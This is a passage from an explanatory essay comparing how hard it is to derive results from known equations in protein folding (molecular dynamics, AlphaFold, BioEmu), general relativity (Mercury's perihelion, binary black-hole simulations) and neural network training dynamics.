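T ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N k₀), with K = 2 exp(−U/kT).

Here N is the number of links, k₀ is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. The 2 is the number of wrong positions for each link. If U is zero, 1 + K is 3 and the formula contains Levinthal's count, 3¹⁰⁰. If U is 2kT, 1 + K falls to 1.27, and 1.27¹⁰⁰ is only about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If each wrong link corrects itself at a rate of a billion times a second, the chain folds in about a second. Raising U to 3kT reduces this to about a microsecond.

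The model is deliberately crude, since it treats every link as independent. In a real protein, residues far apart on the chain touch and hold each other in place. Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes describe the resulting energy landscape as a rugged funnel. Each point on the landscape is a possible shape of the chain, and its height is the energy of that shape. The ground slopes towards the native structure from almost everywhere, with bumps and small pits on the way. A chain can reach the native structure from many starting shapes, so it does not need one special pathway, as Karplus (1997) notes in *The Levinthal paradox*.

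Computer scientists have proved that folding is hard in simplified models. In the best-known one, a chain of units sits on a cubic grid, and each unit either avoids water or does not. The energy drops by one for each contact between water-avoiding units. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the lowest-energy shape in this model is NP-hard. Like the hardness proofs for electrons, their proof is about the worst cases.

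Natural proteins are unlikely to be worst cases, because natural selection favours chains that fold reliably. According to *Folding proteins*, by 1993 efficient programs were finding or coming close to the best shapes of model chains with up to about 60 units. Fast folding also limits the work a simulation needs. If a protein folds in a millisecond, a computer can fold it by simulating a millisecond of its atoms' motion, provided that the forces are right.

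### Following the atoms

The method for doing this, molecular dynamics, begins with a force field, one of the interatomic potentials that chemists write by hand. A typical one gives the energy as

U = Σ k_b(b − b₀)² + Σ k_θ(θ − θ₀)² + Σ V[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + q₁q₂/r).

The first two sums model chemical bonds and the angles between them as springs with resting values b₀ and θ₀. The third is the energy of twisting the chain around a bond by an angle φ. The last is the energy of pairs of atoms at a distance r. Atoms repel when they are very close and attract weakly a little further out, and they also attract or repel according to their electric charges q₁ and q₂. The other letters are constants, which chemists fit to quantum calculations on small molecules and to laboratory measurements.

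The program places the protein in a box of water and gives every atom a position x and a velocity v. It then repeats three operations:

1. Calculate the force F on each atom from the slope of U.
2. Change the atom's velocity by (F/m)Δt, where m is its mass and Δt is the time step.
3. Move the atom by vΔt.

The time step has to be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration. Bonds to hydrogen vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and programs usually hold these bonds rigid so that they can use steps of about 2 femtoseconds. Simulating one millisecond then takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Many processors can share the atoms within a step, but the steps must run one after another because each depends on the positions from the one before.

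### The Anton simulations

The longest all-atom simulation of a protein published before 2010 covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. It failed to fold the protein, a 35-residue one called FiP35, and researchers later attributed the failure to errors in the force field. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, then built a supercomputer called Anton specifically for molecular dynamics. Anton simulated a millisecond in about 100 days, according to Bio-IT World's *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010), which works out to roughly 50,000 simulation steps per second.

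With an improved force field, Anton folded FiP35 from a fully stretched chain to within about 1 ångström (Å) of the measured structure. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, slightly less than the width of an atom. *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) also describes two 100-microsecond runs at a higher temperature, about 122 °C, in which the protein folded eight times and unfolded seven times. Folding took 10 ± 3 microseconds on average, compared with a measured 14. However, the simulated protein melts close to that temperature, about 40 degrees higher than the real one does. The force field therefore made the folded shape too stable, and the agreement in folding time is weaker evidence of the force field's accuracy than it looks.

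*Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (C&EN, 2012) reports that FiP35 folded in the same order every time, which surprised some researchers. One bend of the chain formed first, then a second. The group simulated the two bends separately and found that the first was more stable, which explains the order. In the full-millisecond run, they simulated the already folded protein BPTI. It moved among a few distinct shapes, over a thousand times more slowly than it jiggled within each one.

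A year later the laboratory simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues using a single force field. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) reports more than 400 folding or unfolding events over a total of about 8 milliseconds of simulated time. Eleven of the proteins folded to their measured structures. The twelfth was unstable, so the group replaced it with a relative of the same overall shape, which folded. For eight of the final 12, the most typical folded shape was within 2 Å of the measured structure.

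These simulations are good evidence that the forces between atoms, as chemists approximate them, are enough to fold a protein. But the group had picked small proteins that fold unusually fast. A typical human protein has several hundred residues, and some take seconds or longer to fold. At Anton's speed in 2010, simulating one second would have taken about 270 years, even for a small protein.

### How AlphaFold 2 got round the physics

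John Jumper, a co-author of the 2010 Anton paper, later led the AlphaFold team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and searches databases of billions of sequences for its evolutionary relatives, which contain clues about its shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across many species are probably close in space. The program can also use the measured structures of a few similar proteins as templates.

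One part of the network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. Its design encourages the entries to be consistent with a three-dimensional structure, in which, for example, the distance between two residues can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. A second part turns the table into positions for the atoms, and the network feeds its output back through itself several times to improve it. Finally, a force field removes clashes between atoms, but this doesn't measurably improve the structure's accuracy.

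DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 experimentally measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on the network's own most confident predictions for some 350,000 other sequences. The training adjusted the network until its predicted positions matched the known ones. DeepMind gave it no formula for the energy of a protein and no rule for hydrogen bonds, but it learned to place those bonds correctly.

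The test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of residues close to their correct positions, and the organisers informally consider a score of about 90 as good as an experimental result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest proteins. The median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next-best team. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

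### The end point without the path

The organisers of CASP recognised AlphaFold 2 as a solution to the protein folding problem. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, makes the narrower claim that it "essentially solved" the prediction of structure, while how proteins change shape remains open. "Essentially solved" is a fair description for proteins with one stable shape and many known relatives.

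People have also used "protein folding problem" to mean how, and how fast, a chain reaches its shape. Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance* treats this as a separate, unsolved problem. Chemistry World's *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function* argues that AlphaFold evaded the folding problem, because it found correlations between sequences and structures without finding the rules that connect them.

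If the network had learned the physical rules, the intermediate structures in its calculation might resemble the stages of real folding. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* compared such pathways from AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experimental data. The pathways contained some information about how proteins fold, but they predicted folding less well than a trivial method based on features such as chain length.

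There is better evidence that AlphaFold learned something like an energy function. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showed in 2022 that it can rank candidate structures by quality without seeing any related sequences. But according to Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes*, it needs help to find the lowest point of the energy landscape. Even a perfect energy function would not directly give the folding rate, which also depends on the barriers along the way and how fast the chain moves over them.

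### Learned models of motion

Many proteins work by changing shape, so biologists want to know all the shapes a protein adopts and how much time it spends in each. In equilibrium, the probability of a shape x is proportional to exp(−U(x)/kT). Researchers first tried to get different shapes out of AlphaFold by changing its inputs, but *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* (2026) notes that this gives limited variety and doesn't guarantee the right proportions.

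Newer networks learn the proportions from simulations. The best documented is BioEmu, from Microsoft, which Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*. They trained it first on structures predicted by AlphaFold, then on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, and finally on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. At 2 femtoseconds a step, the simulations amount to about 10¹⁴ steps. The results below are for proteins that differ from those in its training data.

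| What BioEmu had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| Known structures of proteins whose parts make large movements | 83% found |
| Known structures in which part of the protein unfolds | 81% found |
| Hidden pockets, in the shape that holds a small molecule | 86% found |
| The same proteins in their empty shape | 56% found |
| Differences in free energy between shapes, against simulation | average error 0.9 kcal/mol |
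| Stability of the folded shape, against experiment | average error below 0.9 kcal/mol |

Lewis and colleagues also tested the method on Anton's 12 proteins. They trained a separate version on 11 of the proteins and used it to predict the shapes of the twelfth, repeating this for each protein. The average error in free energy was 0.74 kcal/mol, about as large as the difference between two force fields. Each prediction took from under a minute to about an hour on one graphics processor, while the simulations would have taken from 2,000 to more than 100,000 hours.

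BioEmu models single proteins in water at about room temperature. It does not represent membranes or drug molecules, and it predicts the proportions of shapes but not how fast a protein changes between them. The simulations it was trained on also have errors. For complexin II, a flexible protein of 134 residues, one common force field produced a rigid, compact shape, while another tended to break up helices that experimenters had observed. Lewis and colleagues trusted experiments more than simulations, so they used measured stabilities to correct the balance between folded and unfolded shapes in the training data.

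Such models are hard to evaluate when the simulations that would check them take too much computing to run. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests cannot support the claims people make. The group includes Frank Noé, who led the work on BioEmu, and Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, who worked on the Anton simulations. Many tests compare a model with simulations of 10 to 100 nanoseconds, which are too short to contain slow changes of shape. In one case, a model predicted shapes that were missing from its reference data. These would normally count as errors, but much longer simulations showed that they were real. A popular measure of how much each atom moves was also nearly the same whether a protein stayed in one shape or switched among three.

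A model can also reproduce the proportions exactly and still get every rate wrong. If a protein spends 90% of its time closed and 10% open, those proportions are the same whether it opens every microsecond or every second. Olsson and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to predict motion to include at least one test of timing. They also want comparisons with established methods for speeding up simulations, because a model that beats an ordinary simulation may not help a chemist who would have used one of those methods.

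Practice has only partly changed. *CoMoFlow* (2026), from November, tests its model on 82 natural and 100 artificial proteins against simulations of 100 nanoseconds each, a hundredth of the time FiP35 took to fold. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026), also from November, instead scores its models on laboratory measurements, on the grounds that the simulated data are only approximate.

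AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, has been the main model for predicting how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to small molecules. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel found in 2025 that the accuracy of this and similar models falls sharply when a small molecule binds in a way unlike the training examples. That year, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pocket of an enzyme so that the molecule that usually binds there should no longer fit. The models often placed the molecule there anyway, which suggests they had memorised the pocket more than they had learned the forces between atoms.

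Predicting how tightly a molecule binds is a separate task. Researchers at MIT and the company Recursion trained Boltz-2 on a very large collection of laboratory binding measurements and released it in June 2025. On some standard tests, it approached the accuracy of the best simulation methods while running about a thousand times faster.

### Fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold shows that the end point of a complicated physical process can be predicted without simulating the process. This was probably possible because the native structure of a natural protein hardly depends on the route the chain takes, and because evolution has kept sequences that reach it reliably. Theorists knew both facts long before 2020, but nobody turned them into a formula that gives the structure from the forces.

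Instead, DeepMind fitted the shortcut to 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about 50 years. Kohli puts the cost of measuring one structure at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the structures would have cost $17 billion to measure. Training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which cost very little by comparison. Learned weather models similarly rely on decades of recorded weather.

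AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. Folding pathways have no archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank, because experimenters find it extremely difficult to trace the full path of even one protein. Researchers who want to know how a protein folds, or how fast, still have to simulate its atoms or measure the real protein.

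## General relativity, by hand and by supercomputer

Chemists, particle physicists and biologists had their governing equations for decades before they could derive much of what they wanted from them. By contrast, Albert Einstein calculated the first successful prediction of general relativity, his theory of gravity, by hand in November 1915, a week before he published the final equations. But the same equations also govern the merger of two orbiting black holes, which nobody managed to simulate from start to finish until 2005.

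The theory treats gravity as the curvature of space-time. A set of functions called the metric, g_αβ, gives the distance or time between neighbouring points, where α and β each stand for time or one of the three directions of space. Swapping the two labels changes nothing, so there are ten separate functions. The field equations are

R_αβ − ½R g_αβ + Λg_αβ = (8πG/c⁴) T_αβ.

On the right, T_αβ is the density and flow of energy and momentum, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. On the left, R_αβ and R measure curvature, and both are calculated from the metric and its first and second derivatives. The term with Λ, the cosmological constant, matters only over enormous distances. Matter and energy determine how space-time curves, and that curvature determines how matter moves.

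In the empty space around a star or a black hole, Einstein's equations reduce to R_αβ = 0. This looks simple only because R_αβ is an abbreviation. Sperhake (2014), in *The numerical relativity breakthrough for binary black holes*, describes it as ten coupled, nonlinear equations. Written out, they contain products of the metric's derivatives, much as the term (u·∇)u multiplies a fluid's velocity by its own derivative. The equations are nonlinear because a gravitational field has energy, and energy is a source of gravity, so gravity acts on itself as gluons do. A physicist therefore can't describe two black holes by adding the solutions for each one.

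### Mercury and starlight

Two features of the solar system make Einstein's equations easier to solve. First, gravity there is weak. The metric differs from that of flat space-time by about GM/(rc²), where M is the Sun's mass and r the distance from its centre. This is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at the Sun's edge and 3 × 10⁻⁸ at Mercury's orbit, so products of two such differences are very small. Second, the Sun is nearly spherical and far heavier than any planet. The metric then depends only on r, and ten equations in four variables reduce to a few in one variable. Einstein solved these by successive approximation. A month later, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild surprised him with an exact solution.

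For a planet, let u = 1/r and let φ be the angle it has travelled around the Sun. Schwarzschild's solution gives

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/L² + (3GM/c²)u²,

where L is the planet's angular momentum per kilogram. Without the last term this is Newton's equation, and its solution is an ellipse of eccentricity e, u = (GM/L²)(1 + e cos φ). For Mercury, the last term is less than a ten-millionth of the one before it. Putting Newton's ellipse into it produces a small push that varies as cos φ, in time with the orbit itself, so its effect builds up like pushes on a swing. The orbit becomes

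u ≈ (GM/L²)[1 + e cos(φ − δφ)], with δ = 3(GM)²/(c²L²).

The planet now has to travel slightly more than a full circle between one closest approach to the Sun, or perihelion, and the next. The excess is 2πδ. For an ellipse with half its long axis equal to a, L² = GMa(1 − e²), which gives

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)] per orbit.

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. Mercury's orbit has a semi-major axis a of 57.9 million km and an eccentricity e of 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million km. General relativity therefore predicts that the perihelion advances by 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, on each orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the predicted advance adds up to 43 arcseconds. According to *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014), the measured advance that Newton's theory leaves unexplained is also 43 arcseconds per century.

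A ray of light that grazes the Sun's edge bends by

4GM/(c²R) = 4 × 1.477 km / 696,000 km = 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ radians,

or 1.75 arcseconds, where R is the Sun's radius. Newton's theory gives half as much, as *Experimental Tests of General Relativity* (2008) notes, because it leaves out the curvature of space. Both results are first-principles calculations. *Complete calculations of the perihelion precession of Mercury* (2007) works through them using only elementary algebra.

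### Two black holes

Newton's theory has an exact solution for any two bodies, but general relativity has none for two bodies of similar mass. Sperhake points out that a finite mass cannot sit at a single point in general relativity, so the simplest pair of bodies is a pair of black holes. As they orbit, they give off gravitational waves, ripples in the metric that carry away energy, so the orbit shrinks until they merge.

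Centrella, Baker and colleagues (2010), in *The Final Merger of Black-Hole Binaries*, divide the process into three stages. During the inspiral the holes are far apart, and physicists use the post-Newtonian expansion, a series in v²/c², where v is the orbital speed. This ratio is about the same size as GM/(rc²). After the merger, a single distorted black hole settles down, or "rings down", and its distortion is the small parameter. During the merger, neither quantity is small. At the surface of a black hole GM/(rc²) is about a half, and the holes move at a large fraction of the speed of light. The merger produces the strongest burst of waves, which lasts about 100M. Here M stands for the time GM/c³, about 5 microseconds for each solar mass in the system. For a pair totalling 60 solar masses, the burst lasts 0.03 seconds.

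To simulate the merger, physicists slice space-time into a stack of three-dimensional spaces and compute each slice from the one before. They first tried this in the 1960s. In the 1970s they simulated head-on collisions, which are symmetric around the line joining the holes and so need only two dimensions of space. Orbiting holes lack this symmetry, so they need all three. By the late 1990s, three-dimensional simulations of two black holes still typically crashed after 10M to 30M of simulated time, while a single orbit takes more than 100M.

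Six of Einstein's ten equations carry the metric forward in time, and the other four are constraints that every spatial slice must satisfy. An exact solution that satisfies the constraints at the start does so forever, but a computer rounds its numbers, which introduces tiny violations. In some formulations of the equations, these violations grow until they swamp the solution. The formulations are all mathematically equivalent, and for years nobody knew which one a computer could safely use.

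The theory also allows any choice of coordinates, but most choices fail. If time advances at the same rate everywhere, the slices around a single black hole reach the singularity at its centre, where the curvature is infinite, after about 3M. Slowing time near the singularity avoids this but pulls neighbouring grid points increasingly far apart. Many groups also kept each black hole at a fixed place on the grid to make the singularity easier to handle, so the coordinates had to twist as the holes orbited. *The last orbit of binary black holes* attributes the early crashes to this distortion.

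### The breakthroughs of 2005

In early 2005 Frans Pretorius, a physicist at Caltech, announced a simulation in which two equal-mass black holes completed about one orbit, merged and rang down. His paper, *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes*, reports that the merger left a single spinning black hole and that roughly 5% of the original mass was radiated as gravitational waves.

Pretorius used a different form of the field equations, based on harmonic coordinates, in which the highest derivatives look like those of an ordinary wave equation. He also added terms proportional to the constraint violations. These terms are zero in an exact solution, so they don't change the physics, but in a simulation they make small violations die away instead of growing. He cut the inside of each black hole out of the grid, since nothing there can affect the outside, and let the hole move. He listed eight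 features of the program and wrote that some or all of them might explain its stability.

Later that year, groups at the University of Texas at Brownsville and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center independently found another method. They used a form of the equations that many groups already had, and represented each black hole as a "puncture", a point where the metric becomes infinite. Earlier programs had fixed the punctures in place and handled the infinite part with a separate formula. The two groups dropped the formula and let the punctures move across the grid. *Wormholes and trumpets* (2008) calls this "a seemingly small modification" of a method that had failed for years. Physicists were surprised that it worked, since the program computes derivatives across the singularity. They later found that the slices change shape near the hole, so the grid no longer reaches the singularity.

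Faster computers helped, but they don't fully explain the four-decade delay. Pretorius's coarsest runs took only a few days on 128 nodes of a cluster, and the old programs would have crashed on a bigger computer too. The larger obstacle was finding a form of the equations and a set of coordinates that keep errors small, which physicists did through a mixture of mathematics and trial and error.

### What one simulation costs

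The Simulating eXtreme Spacetimes (SXS) collaboration produced the largest public collection of accurate simulations. Scheel, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *The SXS Collaboration's third catalog of binary black hole simulations*, estimate that simulating its 3,756 pairs of black holes took 480 million core-hours. That averages 128,000 core-hours per pair, or about 15 years on a single core, including repeating most simulations at two or three resolutions to measure the error. If a core performs 10 billion operations per second, one pair takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The median simulation covers 22 orbits, whereas Pretorius's highest-resolution runs needed several months on 128 nodes to cover one orbit.

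Much of the improvement came from a better algorithm. Pretorius stored the metric at grid points and estimated its derivatives from neighbouring values. Doubling the resolution this way takes 16 times as much computation, because it requires eight times as many points and twice as many time steps. The collaboration instead writes the metric as a sum of smooth functions, and the error falls exponentially as the sum gets longer. Scheel and colleagues found this method over 1,000 times more efficient than much shorter grid-based simulations of similar accuracy.

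Although a merger is too hard for an expansion, direct simulation works because the solution outside the black holes is smooth. The holes stay nearly round almost until they merge, and they have no equivalent of the small eddies in a turbulent fluid. The relevant lengths run from the size of a hole to about a thousand times that, whatever the mass of the system. General relativity is also a classical theory, so the computer has to follow only one history of the metric, whereas lattice QCD averages over many.

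### Combining expansions, simulations and fits

Detectors had recorded almost 400 gravitational-wave events by late 2026. To find the masses and spins behind a signal, physicists compare it with the predicted waves, or waveforms, for a very large number of possible black-hole pairs. Even for near-circular orbits, a pair has seven properties that can vary: the ratio of the masses and three components of spin for each hole. Covering every combination of ten values per property would require 10 million simulations, about 2,700 times as many as the simulation catalogue holds. Simulations are also too short for low-mass pairs, whose signals can stay in a detector's range for hundreds of cycles.

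Physicists therefore build fast models from the simulations they have. Surrogate models interpolate between simulated waveforms. Phenomenological models fit formulas to them. Effective-one-body models begin with the expansions and use simulations to correct them. They replace the two black holes with a light particle moving around one slightly deformed black hole, much as Newton's two-body problem reduces to a single particle. If H_eff is the particle's energy, the energy of the real pair is

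H = M√[1 + 2ν(H_eff/μ − 1)],

in units where c = 1. Here M is the total mass, μ = m₁m₂/M, and ν = μ/M. The formula for H_eff contains the known terms of the post-Newtonian expansion, along with a few adjustable constants that stand in for the unknown ones.

One such model, which Gamboa, Buonanno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accurate waveforms for generic planar-orbit binary black holes*, includes every term up to the fourth power of v²/c² and most of the fifth for holes that do not spin. They fitted its ten adjustable constants to 425 simulations of nearly circular orbits, then tested it on 319 simulations of elongated orbits. The usual measure of error is the mismatch, which is zero if two waveforms have the same shape and one if they have nothing in common. The median mismatch was about 0.02%, and even the most elongated orbits stayed close to 2%, compared with about 20% for the previous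 version. The improvement for elongated orbits came entirely from better theory, because the fitting used no simulations of such orbits, which a model that only interpolates would have needed.

Foo, Buonanno and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the accuracy of the quasi-circular baseline for the SEOBNR family*, located the point in a signal where this approach loses accuracy. They compared an older effective-one-body model and a surrogate with 565 simulations, including more of the signal each time:

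| Part of the signal included | Median mismatch, effective-one-body | Median mismatch, surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 250M before the peak | 0.0037% | 0.0030% |
| Up to 80M before the peak | 0.0039% | 0.0029% |
| Up to the peak | 0.0091% | 0.0028% |
| Whole signal | 0.013% | 0.0029% |

The model based on expansions nearly matches the surrogate until the last 80M, or about 12 milliseconds for a pair totaling 30 solar masses. Foo and colleagues replaced that stretch with a formula fitted to simulations. Over a range of masses, this cut the median of the largest mismatches to 0.004%, less than a quarter of the older model's. They fitted and tested the new model on the same simulations, so its accuracy on other pairs may be somewhat lower.

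Neural networks can make the last step faster still. Dong (2026), in *A high-precision Transformer model for precessing binary black-hole merger waveforms*, trained a network of 2.6 million parameters on about 2,700 simulations and 41,000 waveforms from earlier models. It produces 445 waveforms a second on one graphics processor, with an average mismatch of 0.15% on 109 simulations kept out of training. It covers only the last 1,620M before the merger and a short time after. DeepMind fitted AlphaFold to measurements of real proteins, but physicists fit all these waveform models to data calculated from the field equations, so they can calculate more wherever a model is weak.

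The models already limit what physicists can learn from some signals. For GW231123, which came from an unusually heavy pair of black holes, different models give noticeably different masses and spins. The mismatch that physicists can tolerate in a model varies inversely with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so if that ratio is ten times higher, the mismatch must be a hundred times smaller.

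### Easy and hard regimes of one theory

Whether a quantity can be calculated by hand depends on whether the particular problem has a small parameter or a strong symmetry, and the form of the law alone does not determine this. Mercury and the merging black holes obey the same equations, but GM/(rc²) is far smaller for Mercury. Chemistry and QCD also have easy regimes. Coupled cluster works for molecules near their resting shape, and asymptotic freedom makes the QCD coupling small at high energies. Comparing Mercury's orbit with a proton's mass therefore sets the easy regime of one theory against the hard regime of another, and does not show that relativity is more tractable than chemistry or QCD.

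Einstein's case also differs from the others because his main achievement was to find a law that nobody knew. In 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier draft of the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe the roughly 50 surviving pages of Einstein and Besso's notes. The answer in the notes is about 1,800 arcseconds a century, because the two men had made the Sun ten times too heavy and its mass is squared in the formula. Both of them found the mistake. The corrected figure was 18 arcseconds, well short of the 43 they needed.

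Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and worked on the draft theory for two more years. When he changed the field equations in November 1915, he had the right answer, 43 arcseconds, within days. The mathematician David Hilbert, who did not know about the earlier attempt, wrote to congratulate him on the speed of his calculation. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes the methods of 1913 and 1915 as virtually identical. The new equations made the difference, and more skilful calculation with the old ones could not have produced the right answer. The earlier calculation did help him find the new equations, since he later gave the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft theory.

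A chemist with the Schrödinger equation or an engineer with the Navier-Stokes equations doesn't need to search for a law. Einstein had the right law in 1915, but physicists took another 90 years to work out what its equations predict for two orbiting black holes. Even if a sufficiently clever reasoner could have inferred relativity from very little data, as some people claim, that reasoner would still have had to work out those predictions.

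## Neural network training: a known rule with results found by running it

The governing equation of neural network training fits on one line once its terms are defined. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixel values of a picture or encoded text. It multiplies them by parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It repeats these steps through many layers. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

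Training also requires data and a loss. For a language model, the data are text in which the next token is already known. The loss L is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. Language models use the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The simplest update rule, gradient descent, moves all the parameters θ a small step downhill:

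θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

The learning rate η sets the size of each step and is a hyperparameter, meaning that the builder chooses it before training. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too long, so most programs use a small random batch each time, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Language models usually train with a variant such as Adam, which replaces ∇L with m/√v, where m and v are running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Parameters with small gradients then move about as far as those with large ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody yet knows why Adam and a newer method called Muon work better than the plain rule on large language models.

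### One update by hand

Take a network with one parameter, ŷ = wx, and one example, x = 2 with the correct answer y = 6. Let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(2w − 6)², with slope 4w − 12.

Start at w = 1, where the loss is 8 and the slope is −8. With η = 0.1, the update gives w = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 2.88. The next update gives 2.28. The correct value is 3, and each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 4η = 0.6, so after t steps

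w = 3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ.

This formula gives the thousandth step without calculating the 999 before it. The 4 is the loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes. If η were above 2/4 = 0.5, the multiplier would be below −1, and w would jump back and forth across 3, landing farther away each time.

Adding a second layer makes training less simple. In the network ŷ = w₁w₂x, the slope for w₁ is 2w₂(2w₁w₂ − 6) and the curvature is 4w₂². Both depend on w₂, which also changes during training. Each parameter's equation therefore involves the other parameter, just as each electron's equation involves the other electrons once they repel each other. A large language model multiplies parameters through dozens of layers.

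### What a full run costs

In the forward calculation, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much again. A training run with N parameters and D tokens therefore needs about

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses this count. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly six times the earlier estimate for following every eddy around a car. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 500 years, and 16,000 of them would need 11 days. With 16 million tokens in each batch, the run takes about 940,000 steps, which have to run one after another, as in molecular dynamics.

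Developers also run many experiments that they never release, and Lourie and colleagues note that these, rather than the final run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. A method for calculating the results of training without running it would therefore be valuable even if it worked only for small models.

### Complexity without opacity

Simon and colleagues describe a training system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss at every step. Physicists had to infer their equations from observations, and they cannot record the wave function of a real molecule in the same way. A training run is both the experiment and the direct simulation, so a wrong equation cannot cause a mismatch between the two.

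They think training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. Its parts interact through nonlinear equations in billions of variables, and the outcome depends on hyperparameters in subtle ways. They are optimistic that simple regularities underlie this complexity. Their argument that training is open to inspection applies fully only to people with the code and data, which companies rarely publish for their strongest models.

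### The edge of stability

The natural expansion for training approximates the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic, using the slopes and curvatures there. With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and its largest value is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, for the same reason as in the one-parameter example.

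Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training small networks on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η. In one run with η = 0.01, it crossed this limit of 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as the quadratic predicts. About 215 steps later, the loss shot up. The quadratic predicts that the loss would keep rising, but in the real network it soon started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

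A very small learning rate could avoid this, but training would be slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate that stayed below the limit and 1,000 with a larger one. In a standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. The simplest expansion therefore fails at most of the learning rates people want to use.

Almost nobody trains on the full data at every step, so for some years it was unclear how far this applied to language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the same rise and plateau in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a substitute for the sharpness that takes less computation. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the quadratic approximation on language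 models of up to 787 million parameters. They stopped training at various points, replaced the loss with the approximation, and compared what happened next.

The quadratic failed in two ways. In some directions the loss curves downwards, like the top of a hill, so the quadratic falls without limit at any learning rate, while the true loss stays finite. This happened throughout training. Even after Cai and colleagues corrected for this downward curvature in one run, the quadratic diverged at 1.2 times the learning rate in use, though it remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times. The run was therefore close to the limit of stability. Most of their runs were also close to it, except when the learning rate became small, as it does near the end of training, or when the batches were small.

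Theorists have since worked out why the sharpness stops rising near 2/η. The oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, an effect that appears only in the third-order terms of the expansion. Simon and colleagues write that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Sensitivity to settings and to chance

Some learning rates make training diverge and others let it succeed. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between them for a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 parameters, trained on 272 random examples. Sohl-Dickstein gave the two layers separate learning rates, trained the network for 500 steps at every point on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 pairs, and then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, by a factor of two each time. New detail kept appearing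 over more than ten powers of ten. The same happens in the Mandelbrot set, which also comes from repeating a simple formula and recording where the result diverges.

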